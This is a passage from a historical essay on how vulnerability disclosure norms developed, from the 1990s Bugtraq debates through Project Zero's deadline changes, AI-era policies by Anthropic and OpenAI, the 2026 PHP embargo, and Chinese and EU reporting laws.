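Publishing flaws also helped the people who found them. Goerzen and Coleman, who interviewed dozens of participants, describe Bugtraq as a place where hackers with underground reputations could talk to staff at NASA or a university and earn their trust. A good post showed potential employers what its author could do. One interviewee began using his real name because he wanted a career in security and credit for his work. By the end of the decade, hackers could call themselves security researchers. The firm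 @stake acquired L0pht, a Boston group known for attacking Windows passwords, and Microsoft later hired some of its former critics. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, praises Goerzen and Coleman's history on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

Critics of full disclosure stressed the self-interest involved, and some compared the pressure on vendors to extortion. Strickland's *SCO* (1994) quotes a reply from the company's side in the SCO dispute that thanked 8LGM for its bug reports but not for its "infoterrorism". Another message from that side, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, describes the group as former "black hat" types trying to wear a white hat. McClure and Scambray, who had written a book on hacking techniques and defended full disclosure, admitted that people sometimes abused it for marketing or self-promotion.

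The details are just as useful to someone in der Mouse's position if the finder is ambitious. But ambition affects the timing, because a finder who waits for a slow vendor risks losing the credit to someone else. CERT and similar teams could also offer credit, but generally only to people who had reported quietly and helped with the fix. Spafford explained that they didn't thank those who posted exploits because people thank whoever helps them change a flat tyre, not whoever scattered broken glass in the driveway.

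## The case for restraint, and how "responsible" disclosure became "coordinated"

When Bugtraq's members argued about exploits in 1994, most of them had in mind an attacker who could work out how to use a flaw after reading about it. By 2000 many attackers lacked that skill. They downloaded a finished program, ran it against one address after another and broke into any machine it worked on. Marcus Ranum, chief technology officer of a company that made intrusion-detection software, called them script kiddies, a name he says he coined. In a keynote speech on 26 July 2000 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, he blamed people who published exploits for the growing number of script kiddies. Lemos (2000) reports that Ranum called the makers of hacking tools "weapons dealers". In a passage that the University of Fribourg has archived, he compared script kiddies to cockroaches, and security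 analysts to people who complain about the infestation while putting roach food down the hall.

### The people who never read Bugtraq

Ranum was mainly worried about third parties. His October 2000 column in ;login:, *The Network Police Blotter*, describes ordinary users who don't care about security and want to get on with their work. They don't follow mailing lists or keep their systems up to date. When someone posts an exploit, they may be under attack within hours and have no idea why. Publication brings credit to finders and information to expert administrators, but it mostly exposes these users to attacks.

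The argument depends on the difference between knowing about a flaw and being able to use it. A Victorian who learned lock-picking from Tomlinson's treatise still needed tools and a steady hand. Schneier, a cryptographer who on the whole supported full disclosure, explains in *Crypto-Gram* (2001) that once somebody has written a software attack tool, it can be copied for free and used by people with no skill, which raises the danger by orders of magnitude. Ranum granted that some attackers might already know of a flaw when its finder published it, but he thought they were usually few. He added that many flaws came to light only because researchers had gone looking for something to publish.

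He also thought that defenders gained less than advocates claimed. Programmers had little to learn from each new case, because almost every flaw was of a familiar type, such as the unchecked copy that let in the Morris worm. *Script Kiddiez Suck*, the slides for the speech, put the share at 99 per cent (Ranum, 2000). Administrators could test their machines with a tool that only reported which programs needed an upgrade. Exploits also did not seem to frighten users into patching, since a survey by Dan Farmer had found documented holes at more than 60 per cent of internet sites.

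Ranum's evidence about vendors was weaker. In his column, he called the record contradictory. Microsoft had sometimes issued patches quickly, but it had left its password system open to L0pht's cracking tool despite the publicity. He conceded that some vendors probably did act only when forced. In the slides, he claimed more boldly that full disclosure had not visibly improved software or sped up fixes, and asked why security was getting worse if the practice worked. But the internet was also growing fast, and Ranum himself expected home broadband to bring more trouble, so break-ins could have increased even if vendors were fixing flaws much faster.

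He did not want finders to keep flaws quiet for ever. He said they could work with the vendor or tell a national newspaper that the vendor was covering something up. If they insisted on releasing an exploit, they could warn users two or three weeks ahead to switch off the program. He also wanted software that patched itself, and he wanted to hold accountable both vendors that sold dangerous products and people who released exploits irresponsibly. Like the early notice that der Mouse had wanted from CERT in 1994, the advance warning would show attackers which program to study.

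IT World Canada reported that the speech caused an uproar and that several speakers and audience members repeated the argument that publicity forces vendors to fix their products. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) quotes Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, defending the release of exploits. Levy accepted that exploits were the most contentious part of full disclosure, but said they were often the best way to explain a problem and that some vendors would not act without proof. L0pht had turned this argument into a slogan. Its website quoted Microsoft dismissing a vulnerability as "entirely theoretical", and below that described L0pht as "making the theoretical practical since 1992".

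### Scott Culp and "information anarchy"

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made a similar case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, published on the company's website. Five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had spread across the internet in the previous year, and Culp (2001) accused the security community of supplying the blueprints for them. He used "information anarchy" to mean deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw, without regard for how people might use them.

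Culp wanted finders to tell the vendor and work with it on a patch. Once the patch was ready, they should publish which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves, but leave out exploit code and attack instructions. He accepted testing tools if they did no harm and only a legitimate administrator could use them. In the Larkmail case, the advisory could have told customers that a malicious attachment might take over their server, and that they should install the update or switch off attachment indexing, but it would have left out Ines's 300-character file name.

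He told Lemos (2001), in *Security woes*, that Microsoft was asking for self-restraint and did not want laws against posting exploits. But the essay suggests some commercial pressure, since it advises customers to ask security consultants about their policy on information anarchy before hiring them.

Culp's main evidence was that the worms used the same techniques as published exploits, and in some cases identical code and file names. This is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how many of the worm writers could have managed without help, and Culp expected clever attackers to go on writing worms anyway. He also pointed out that vendors had patched the flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, and that few users had installed the patches. This counts against the idea that exploits frighten people into patching. It also weakens his case for withholding details,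 because anyone with enough skill could have worked out the flaws from the patches. Withholding the details would have stopped only the less skilled writers, though they were the ones he and Ranum worried about most.

Culp argued that an administrator doesn't need to understand a flaw to fix it, any more than someone needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. The comparison fits customers who have a patch, but not someone like der Mouse, who had to repair his own system. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, adds that even an administrator with a patch might use an exploit to check that the patch works.

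Large companies and security vendors received the essay well and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Redmond Channel Partner's *Those Pesky Whistle Blowers* (2002) objects that full disclosure had become accepted practice because vendors otherwise had no incentive to fix anything. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy, in a reply quoted by the University of Fribourg, wrote that Culp had entirely missed that the cinema was on fire, and Schneier made the same point. Culp, however, was willing to warn users about flaws and objected only to explaining how to exploit them, so the retort works better against people who want to hide flaws.

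Schneier agreed with Culp more than the cinema exchange suggests. He thought finders should warn the vendor, name a date a few weeks away and stick to it. He also called distributing easy-to-use exploits irresponsible and possibly criminal. But he insisted on demonstration code, because Microsoft and others dismissed flaws without it and because he saw no other way to verify a patch. The two men therefore disagreed about a fairly narrow range of code, between a proof of concept and a finished tool. Schneier admitted the boundary was unclear. L0pht's password cracker, for example, was by then on sale as a tool for network administrators.

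They disagreed more about what should happen when a vendor did nothing. Culp's essay sets no time limit for a patch, and Schneier noticed that it never promises quick repairs in return for silence. Microsoft's first critical update for Windows XP had just fixed at least one flaw that the company had not yet described. Culp told Lemos that Microsoft would say nothing about it until patches for other affected products were ready, however long that took.

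### Four sets of rules

People who agreed that the vendor should be told about a flaw first still had to settle how much time it would get and who would decide on requests for more. Between 2000 and 2003, they could choose among four sets of rules.

A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote the earliest of these disclosure policies. Vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance, or that a finder had broken some unwritten standard of notice, so he wrote a standard down. He announced it on Bugtraq on 12 June 2000 in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. In October 2000 he released *RFPolicy v2.0*, which he described as less strict about timeframes and stricter about communication. Version 2.0 gave the vendor five working days to reply. The finder was to hold off as long as the vendor stayed in touch and had good reasons for needing time, but could publish if the vendor fell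 silent for another five working days. Shepherd, quoted by the University of Fribourg, points out that the policy left the content of the announcement, including any exploit, entirely to the finder.

Under a rule that took effect on 9 October 2000, CERT/CC promised to publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It would not distribute exploits, because in its experience few people benefited from them compared with the number harmed by attackers. It justified publishing without a patch on the grounds that finders who saw no other route to publication often went public themselves to coerce the vendor. After twelve years of waiting for vendors, CERT had accepted Bugtraq's argument about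 pressure but still rejected its argument about exploits.

Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of @stake wanted something more official. In February 2002 they submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Christey (2002) says in *it's all about timing* that much of the draft came from RFPolicy, which concentrated on the researcher, and that the draft added matching duties for vendors. A vendor had to acknowledge a report within seven days and should try to fix the flaw within 30. If it couldn't, it had to give specific reasons, and the finder should allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith. The vendor could also request a grace period of up to 30 days, in which customers installed the patch and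 the finder held back details that would help someone write an exploit. Christey and Wysopal warned vendors and customers not to assume that holding back details would prevent an exploit.

The last set came from the industry. In November 2001 Culp announced a coalition of Microsoft and several security firms, which became the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). Its guidelines, published in July 2003, gave vendors seven days to acknowledge a report and treated 30 days as a starting point for agreeing on when the patch would be ready. Finders were then to withhold details useful to attackers for another 30 days.

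| Rules | Vendor's time to reply | Time to publication | Who decides | What the finder or coordinator withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy, version 2 | 5 working days | No fixed date while the vendor keeps in touch | The finder | Whatever the finder chooses |
| CERT/CC | None stated | 45 days, with or without a patch | CERT/CC, after negotiating with the vendor | Exploits, permanently |
| Christey and Wysopal | 7 days | 30 days as a target, with extensions | Finder and vendor, with a coordinator for disputes | Details that help exploit writers, for up to 30 days if the vendor asks |
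| OIS | 7 days | 30 days as a starting point | Finder and vendor | Details that help attackers, for 30 days after the patch |

Ines reported the Larkmail flaw on 4 March and got a reply the next day, so RFPolicy would have set no date for publication. CERT/CC's 45 days would have run out on 18 April, two days before the patch was ready, so the company would have had to negotiate a short extension. Christey and Wysopal's target would have been 3 April. The company would then have had to explain the delay, and Ines should have accepted a good explanation. If the company had asked for the full grace period after its release on 11 May, she would have kept her proof of concept private until 10 June, by which time at least half the administrators had installed the patch.

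The rules would have differed most if the company had never replied. Ines could have published everything after about a week under RFPolicy, while the draft would have had her ask a coordinator to try contacting the company again, and eventually work with the coordinator to announce the flaw.

Nobody had measured how long a patch ought to take. CERT/CC defended its 45-day deadline as already tough for a large organisation to meet. Defending the 30-day period on Bugtraq, Christey wrote that he didn't think good statistics existed on how long vendors needed.

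### Why the IETF draft failed

Christey and Wysopal withdrew their draft within months. In December 2002 Christey explained that many people in the IETF's security advisory group had questioned whether it should take on "human practices" when its business was technical protocols. The draft would have been hard to agree on anyway. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments, and even the 30 days were disputed. Some researchers and administrators wanted less time, and some vendors wanted more. Christey had chosen the IETF because it was international and anyone could comment on its documents. He knew of no equivalent organisation for human practices.

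That left OIS, a group of companies that included Wysopal's employer, but according to Christey the group did not provide open discussion. Fisher (2003) reports in *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* that security researchers criticized the OIS guidelines as soon as they came out.

Morgenstern, Parker and Hardy (2002), in *It's Time to be Responsible*, had already attacked Microsoft's arrangement with the security firms. As they described it, the firms would send what they found to Microsoft, which would decide whether and when to fix it, and outsiders might never find out. They complained that Microsoft had kept one Windows XP flaw secret for almost two months, although users could have protected themselves with personal firewalls. They still favoured responsible disclosure, but objected to leaving the decision to the vendor. They wanted finders to go to the vendor first and,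 if it did nothing, to publish the flaw without an exploit.

The industry's rules also revived the old complaint about insiders. Internet Security Systems, another firm in the coalition, announced in 2002 that it would tell paying subscribers about a flaw one day after telling the vendor. Subscribers would learn the type of flaw and which part of the product it affected, but no technical details. Shepherd asked what would stop an attacker from subscribing.

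### The dispute over the word "responsible"

Christey and Wysopal used "responsible" to mean following a formal, repeatable process, and most of their absolute requirements fell on vendors. Vendors had to accept reports from people who weren't their customers, for example, and credit finders who followed the process. The draft lapsed, but people kept using the term, usually for the simpler rule that a finder should tell the vendor and wait for a patch. Under that rule, a finder who published after five days was irresponsible, even though a vendor could ignore a report for a year without doing anything wrong. In 1994, by contrast, Bennett Todd had called it irresponsible to hide the details of a hole that attackers were already using.

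Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher who had once given Microsoft 24 hours' notice of a flaw in Internet Explorer, complained in August 2002 that people on Bugtraq were calling anyone irresponsible who didn't report new flaws early to CERT or SecurityFocus. Christey replied that other groups could act as coordinators too, and that the next version of the draft would only suggest using one. Christey also worried about official interest in responsible disclosure. The White House's cybersecurity adviser, Richard Clarke, had taken up the idea, but Christey thought Clarke's staff did not fully account for the many finders who were amateurs or lived outside the United States.

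Rain Forest Puppy had tried not to judge other finders. In November 2000 he wrote that there were as many sound reasons for not using a policy as for using one, and hoped that if anyone was ostracised for breaking RFPolicy, it would only be him. His policy also shows how loosely people used the labels. Cencini, Yu and Chan (2005), in *Software Vulnerabilities*, treat RFPolicy as a method of full disclosure, although it was the main model for the responsible disclosure draft.

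### The summer of 2010

On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the Windows XP help system that let a malicious web page run commands on a visitor's computer. He asked Microsoft to commit to a fix within 60 days, and Microsoft said it would not know its schedule until the end of the week. On 10 June he posted the details and a working exploit to the Full-Disclosure mailing list, saying that he was acting independently of Google. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 15 June, and by the end of the month it had recorded attacks on more than 10,000 computers. It released a patch on 13 July.

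The attacks were just what Ranum and Culp had warned of. But the patch arrived 38 days after the report, well within the limit that Microsoft had been unwilling to promise. It is impossible to tell from this one case whether the patch would have arrived so soon without the publicity.

On 20 July Ormandy and six colleagues at Google published a post called "Rebooting Responsible Disclosure". They complained that vendors were using responsible disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, and that the name made finders who refused to wait look improper. They argued that leaving a flaw open that long could itself be irresponsible, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software, after which the finder could publish.

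Two days later Microsoft announced that it was replacing "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Under the new policy, if attacks began before a patch was ready, the finder and vendor could go public early and focus on how users could protect themselves. Microsoft did not accept Google's deadline, because it thought some flaws needed much longer to fix than others.

This was mostly a change of name. Finders were still expected to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish, as Culp had asked in 2001, and the policy set no limit on the wait. The exception for attacks was a real concession from Microsoft, but CERT/CC had made a similar one ten years earlier. The new name no longer implied that finders who published early were irresponsible, and it made the vendor's part more visible, since coordination requires the vendor to respond. In April 2011 Microsoft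 applied the policy to its own employees when they found flaws in other companies' products. Google proposed a bigger change in practice, and its security team later enforced its own deadline through Project Zero.

### An international standard

In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 29147, the kind of international document on coordinated disclosure that Christey had wanted. The ISO (2014) standard is a voluntary guide for vendors on how to receive reports of flaws and tell users about the remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and repair the flaws.

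CERT/CC notes that the 2018 edition divides the elements of a vendor's disclosure policy into required, recommended and optional. The vendor has to say how finders can contact it, but a disclosure timeline is optional.

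## The case for fixed deadlines, from Project Zero's 90 days to 30

The ISO standard let each vendor decide whether to publish a timeline. Project Zero, which Google set up in the same year, imposed a deadline on vendors. When its researchers first reported a flaw, they told the vendor that they would publish the details after 90 days, whether or not a patch was ready.

Earlier rules also set a number of days, but mostly as a starting point for negotiation. When the date is negotiable, the finder has to judge whether the vendor has a good reason for wanting another month, which is hard because only the vendor knows how the patch is going. Disputes over extensions also tend to come late, when the finder's only leverage is a threat to publish.

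Setting a date in the first message avoids most of this. The vendor can plan around it from the start, and the finder has nothing left to decide. Because the deadline is the same length for everyone, a large vendor can't get more time by being an important partner. The drawback is that Project Zero has to publish even when a vendor has a very good reason for delay, since vendors would otherwise go back to preparing excuses. Project Zero says that by July 2025 it had extended the deadline for 10 of 2,103 reports. These came from five episodes, including a design flaw in Apple's operating systems, which got 145 days, and the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

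Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short run. Its reports typically describe one flaw in the chain an attacker needs, and turning that flaw into a reliable attack takes a lot more work. Anyone able to do that work could usually find a substitute flaw. Vendors also miss few deadlines, and when they miss one, a patch usually follows soon. This argument depends on the extra work being hard, which is a less safe assumption now that AI models can do much of it.

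### From 90 days to 90+30

At first, Project Zero published a flaw's details when the vendor released a patch or when 90 days ran out, whichever came first, even if a patch was nearly ready. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's monthly patch release, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response, complained publicly that customers might suffer as a result. The next month Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period, but only for vendors that committed to releasing a patch within that time.

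In January 2020 Project Zero began a trial in which it waited the full 90 days by default before publishing details of a flaw, even if the vendor patched it in the first week. Under the old rule, a quick patch also led to earlier publication, perhaps before most customers had updated. Under the trial, a quick patch gave customers more time to update before the details became public. Project Zero also hoped that vendors would use the 90 days to repair flaws thoroughly, because some hasty patches had blocked only the method of attack shown in its report.

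The trial did not noticeably speed up patches, and vendors still worried that details would appear before customers had updated. In April 2021 Project Zero therefore separated the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. Under this rule, known as 90+30, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days after the patch to publish the details. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90, or on day 120 if the vendor had used the grace period. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days instead of 90. Project Zero expected to shorten the periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but it kept 90+30 for more than five years.

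By 2025 Project Zero's researchers were looking mainly at chips, drivers and other components that reach users inside other firms' products. Fixes for these components take much longer to reach users because of the upstream patch gap. From 29 July 2025, the team announced each report within about a week of filing it, without technical details. Willis hoped that downstream firms would then ask the component's maker about the flaw, and that outsiders could see how long a fix took to reach a device. He conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors that don't supply other firms, but these had become a minority.

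In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that a notice with no indication of severity could easily cause needless panic. He also objected that Google is not a neutral finder, because it gains when customers lose confidence in its competitors. Ian McKellar, a reader, replied that half the flaws then on the list were in Google's own products. That is decent evidence against favouritism, though Google still employs the people who choose what to examine.

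### "Full X"

On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would stop tying publication to the patch. Under the new rule, "Full X", it publishes a flaw X days after reporting it. X started at 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The change stems largely from her view that AI has sped up both rediscovery and the exploitation of patches. She thinks the 30 days after a patch had come to give users "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero's workload was another reason. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a single flaw counted as fixed. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the disclosure date, so software can manage the schedule.

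The policy no longer includes a grace period. Project Zero will still handle a flaw separately if attackers are using it, and may publish early if the details are already public or the vendor asks it to. Silvanovich also says Project Zero may make a rare exception, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

The Larkmail patch was ready on 20 April, 47 days after Ines reported the flaw. The table shows how long after her report Ines would have published the details if the company had released the patch that day and she had followed Project Zero's rules. It also includes a slower vendor for comparison.

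| Rule | In force from | Vendor patches on day 47 | Vendor patches on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, or the patch if sooner | 2014 | Day 47 | Day 83 |
| Full 90 days by default (trial) | January 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 90+30 | April 2021 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| Full 90 | 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 60 | 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60, 23 days before the patch |
| Full 30 | 3 January 2028 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

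With a vendor as quick as Larkmail's, Full 90 gives customers 43 days to install the patch before the details appear, compared with 30 under 90+30, the rule it replaced. Full 60 gives them 13 days. Under Full 30, Ines would have published on 3 April, while the company was still working on the patch.

Full X rewards early patching with a longer silence, but Silvanovich thinks silence after a patch protects hardly anyone. If she is right, the reward is worth little, and the rule's main attraction is that it leaves nothing to argue about.

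She did not go straight to 30 days, because the vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports warned against it. They worried mainly that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also expected engineers to fix minor flaws with tight deadlines before more serious flaws without them, and thought that a vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Phasing in the cuts gives vendors time to adapt, but it doesn't stop deadlines from pushing minor flaws ahead of serious ones. Project Zero had heard that complaint before, and hoped that more researchers would set deadlines so that vendors would go back to ranking flaws by their impact. But a vendor with thirty urgent reports and only enough engineers to handle twenty will miss ten deadlines however it ranks the flaws.

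### Anthropic's version

Three days later Anthropic, whose Claude models find flaws in other people's software, said it would cut its own 90-day deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The change starts with reports made on 1 January 2027, a year before Project Zero reaches 30 days. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reasons as Project Zero. The old norms were based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and Anthropic believes neither is still true.

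Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich ignores severity when setting dates because it has no effect on whether an attacker will find a flaw, only on how much damage follows. But the damage is a reason to hurry, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense if the main danger is an attacker who finds one in secret. The shorter deadline becomes a problem if there is still no patch on day 30, because serious flaws are also the most dangerous to publish. Project Zero's policy at least avoids arguments with vendors about severity ratings.

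Anthropic also makes more exceptions. It will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose fix requires changing a shared technical standard. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic still withholds full technical details after a patch, though for 30 days, down from 45. If a vendor patches a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic will publish the details on day 50, whereas Project Zero will publish them on day 30 once Full 30 is in force.

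Anthropic has been less strict in practice, too. It acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after its existing 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero would normally have published them at the deadline. Maintainers might reasonably wonder how firm the new 30 days will be.

### Volunteers, distributors and trust

Thirty days is tight even for a company with a security team, and many reports go to volunteers who maintain open-source projects in their spare time. Anthropic tries to help by sending a patch or workaround where it can, and by agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends one project many findings. Several of these volunteers have decided they would rather have no embargoes than longer ones.

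Bressers (2026) explains why in *Dear Open Source Developers*. A maintainer working under embargo can't use the project's public code store or automated tests, because either would reveal the fix, and can't ask the usual volunteers to review it. The maintainer also has to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because someone forgot a step. He praises curl, a widely used program for transferring data, for moving reports of low and medium severity to its public bug tracker. Anthropic, by contrast, allows minor flaws more time in private than serious ones. Bressers admits that the benefits he expects are speculation, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

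The Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that they usually keep a report private for at most seven days and treat anything found with AI's help as public from the start, since several researchers often find the same flaw within a day. They post the fix openly, where automated tests can check it, but keep the code that triggers the flaw private. Withholding that code probably delays attackers less than it once did, because Pu and colleagues' AI agent could often write such code from the fix alone. In the oss-sec mailing list's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley was also tempted to treat AI-found flaws as public and stop working on them under embargo.

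Red Hat, which distributes Linux to large companies, defends the slower process. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that however fast AI finds and exploits flaws, disclosure still needs a process run by people and built on trust. MuyLinux's Spanish article of the same title, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), points out that experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. This explains well why patches take time, but it gives no reason to think attackers will take as long. Silvanovich and Anthropic base their shorter deadlines on how quickly attackers can act.

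Publishing even a few hours early can also break trust. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes how his employer, the security firm Semgrep, prepared protections for its customers ahead of an announcement, but another company published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue, a former member of L0pht, which made its name by embarrassing Microsoft, concedes that vendors stall but argues that an embargo works only if everyone who gets advance notice keeps quiet.

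### The PHP flaws of 2026

A much larger embargo had nearly succeeded the month before. It concerned PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of the Foundation's contracted developers noticed in 2024 that a request which ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data behind, and that PHP might later treat the data as valid. Nobody could show how to attack a server this way. The security team considered several fixes, but all had serious drawbacks, and because the team worked by consensus, it could not settle on one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. Because no outsider had reported the problem, nobody outside the team could hold it to a deadline.

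On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, using an OpenAI model, reported a way to run commands on a server through the same weakness. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. The Foundation made the fix its top priority, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. PHP released patches for this flaw and a related one on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

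Full 60 would have made the flaw public on 10 October, and Full 30, or Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws, on 10 September. Perhaps a shorter deadline would have forced the team to accept an imperfect fix in August, which might have been better than two years of indecision. It might also have exposed most of the web to an unpatched flaw. The case shows that an urgent effort by a project with paid staff can take more than 60 days. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, since a working demonstration had already persuaded the team to hurry.

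The flaws stayed secret until the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers began circulating online. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the Foundation blamed Chainguard, a company that supplies businesses with ready-built open-source software. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and the decision wrong. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. If so, at least one outsider already knew something by 17 October, which would be a stronger argument for ending the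 embargo for everybody than for a single supplier protecting its own customers first. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, adds that many websites went offline as a precaution before the patches arrived.

### OpenAI's staged plan

OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that it led the coalition that responded to the PHP flaws, while PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes. It has since proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the process. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around the fix. They then tell organisations that need a head start, such as a hosting company that has to test a workaround or a security firm that can write filters to block attacks. Governments come next, which for PHP included the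 White House and CISA. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators, and after the release everyone helps users install the patch.

Maintainers make the final decision about who learns of a vulnerability early. They should consider how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret, and give it only the details its job requires. This is a more careful answer than CERT had for Perry Metzger in 1994, but someone still has to decide who is told early.

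Project Zero, by contrast, refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. PHP is a hard case for both approaches. A few large hosting and security companies could use filters to protect millions of websites until their owners updated, so telling those companies early was worth some risk. But the group was large enough to leak. OpenAI says that a leak, an attack or a stalled fix should lead the group to reconsider its timetable, but it sets no deadline. It has asked maintainers and operators how long these embargoes should last.

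### Deadlines set by law

OpenAI chose to tell governments about the PHP flaws. Chinese and EU law requires some vendors to report flaws to governments, on much shorter deadlines than any finder sets.

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The ministry shares these reports with the police ministry and the national response team. Finders may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a remedy, unless they consult the vendor and the authorities first. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. Finders in China therefore can't simply follow Project Zero's practice of announcing a date and keeping to it. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An Alibaba engineer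 had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, and the company had told the program's maintainers but had not promptly told the ministry.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report a flaw only once they learn that attackers are using it. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no more than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In an open letter about the draft law, dozens of security specialists warned that it would create a store of unpatched flaws that intelligence agencies could misuse and attackers could steal. This objection is stronger in China, where the ministry also receives reports of flaws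 that no attacker has found.

If Larkmail's maker had been subject to the Chinese rule, it would have had to report the flaw by 6 March, two days after Ines's message. Under the European law, it would not have had to report the flaw until it learned of the attacks that began on 1 April, and it would then have had a day to send a first warning. It would also have had to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves, so it could no longer have kept quiet about switching off attachment indexing.

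## Does the threat of publication make vendors patch sooner?

Fixed deadlines, and 8LGM's refusal to delay its advisories in 1994, depend on the belief that vendors work faster when they expect publication. Spafford wanted better evidence for this than stories about individual patches. Economists at Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, later tried to provide it, first with a model of how a vendor decides when to patch and then with a study of what vendors had done.

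### A vendor's reasons to wait

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, imagine a coordinator who tells a vendor about a flaw and will publish it after a protected period of length *T*. The vendor chooses *τ*, the time at which it releases a patch. Its choice depends on four things:

- *C*(*τ*) is the cost of having a patch ready by time *τ*. It falls as *τ* grows, because a rushed patch means overtime and taking engineers off other work.
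- *l*(*y*) is what customers lose if attackers can use the flaw for a length of time *y*.
- *λ* is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, between 0 and 1.
- *F*(*x*) is the chance that attackers have found the flaw on their own by time *x*.

The vendor wants to make *C*(*τ*) + *λθ* as small as possible, where *θ* is the loss that customers can expect. If the patch arrives after publication, that loss is

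*θ* = ∫₀ᵀ *l*(*τ* − *x*) d*F*(*x*) + [1 − *F*(*T*)] *l*(*τ* − *T*).

The integral covers the cases in which attackers find the flaw at some time *x* before publication and use it until the patch arrives. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *F*(*T*), they learn of it from the publication and can use it for a period of *τ* − *T*. If the patch arrives before publication, attackers can do harm only if they find the flaw before the patch arrives. The formula assumes customers install the patch at once, so there is no patch gap.

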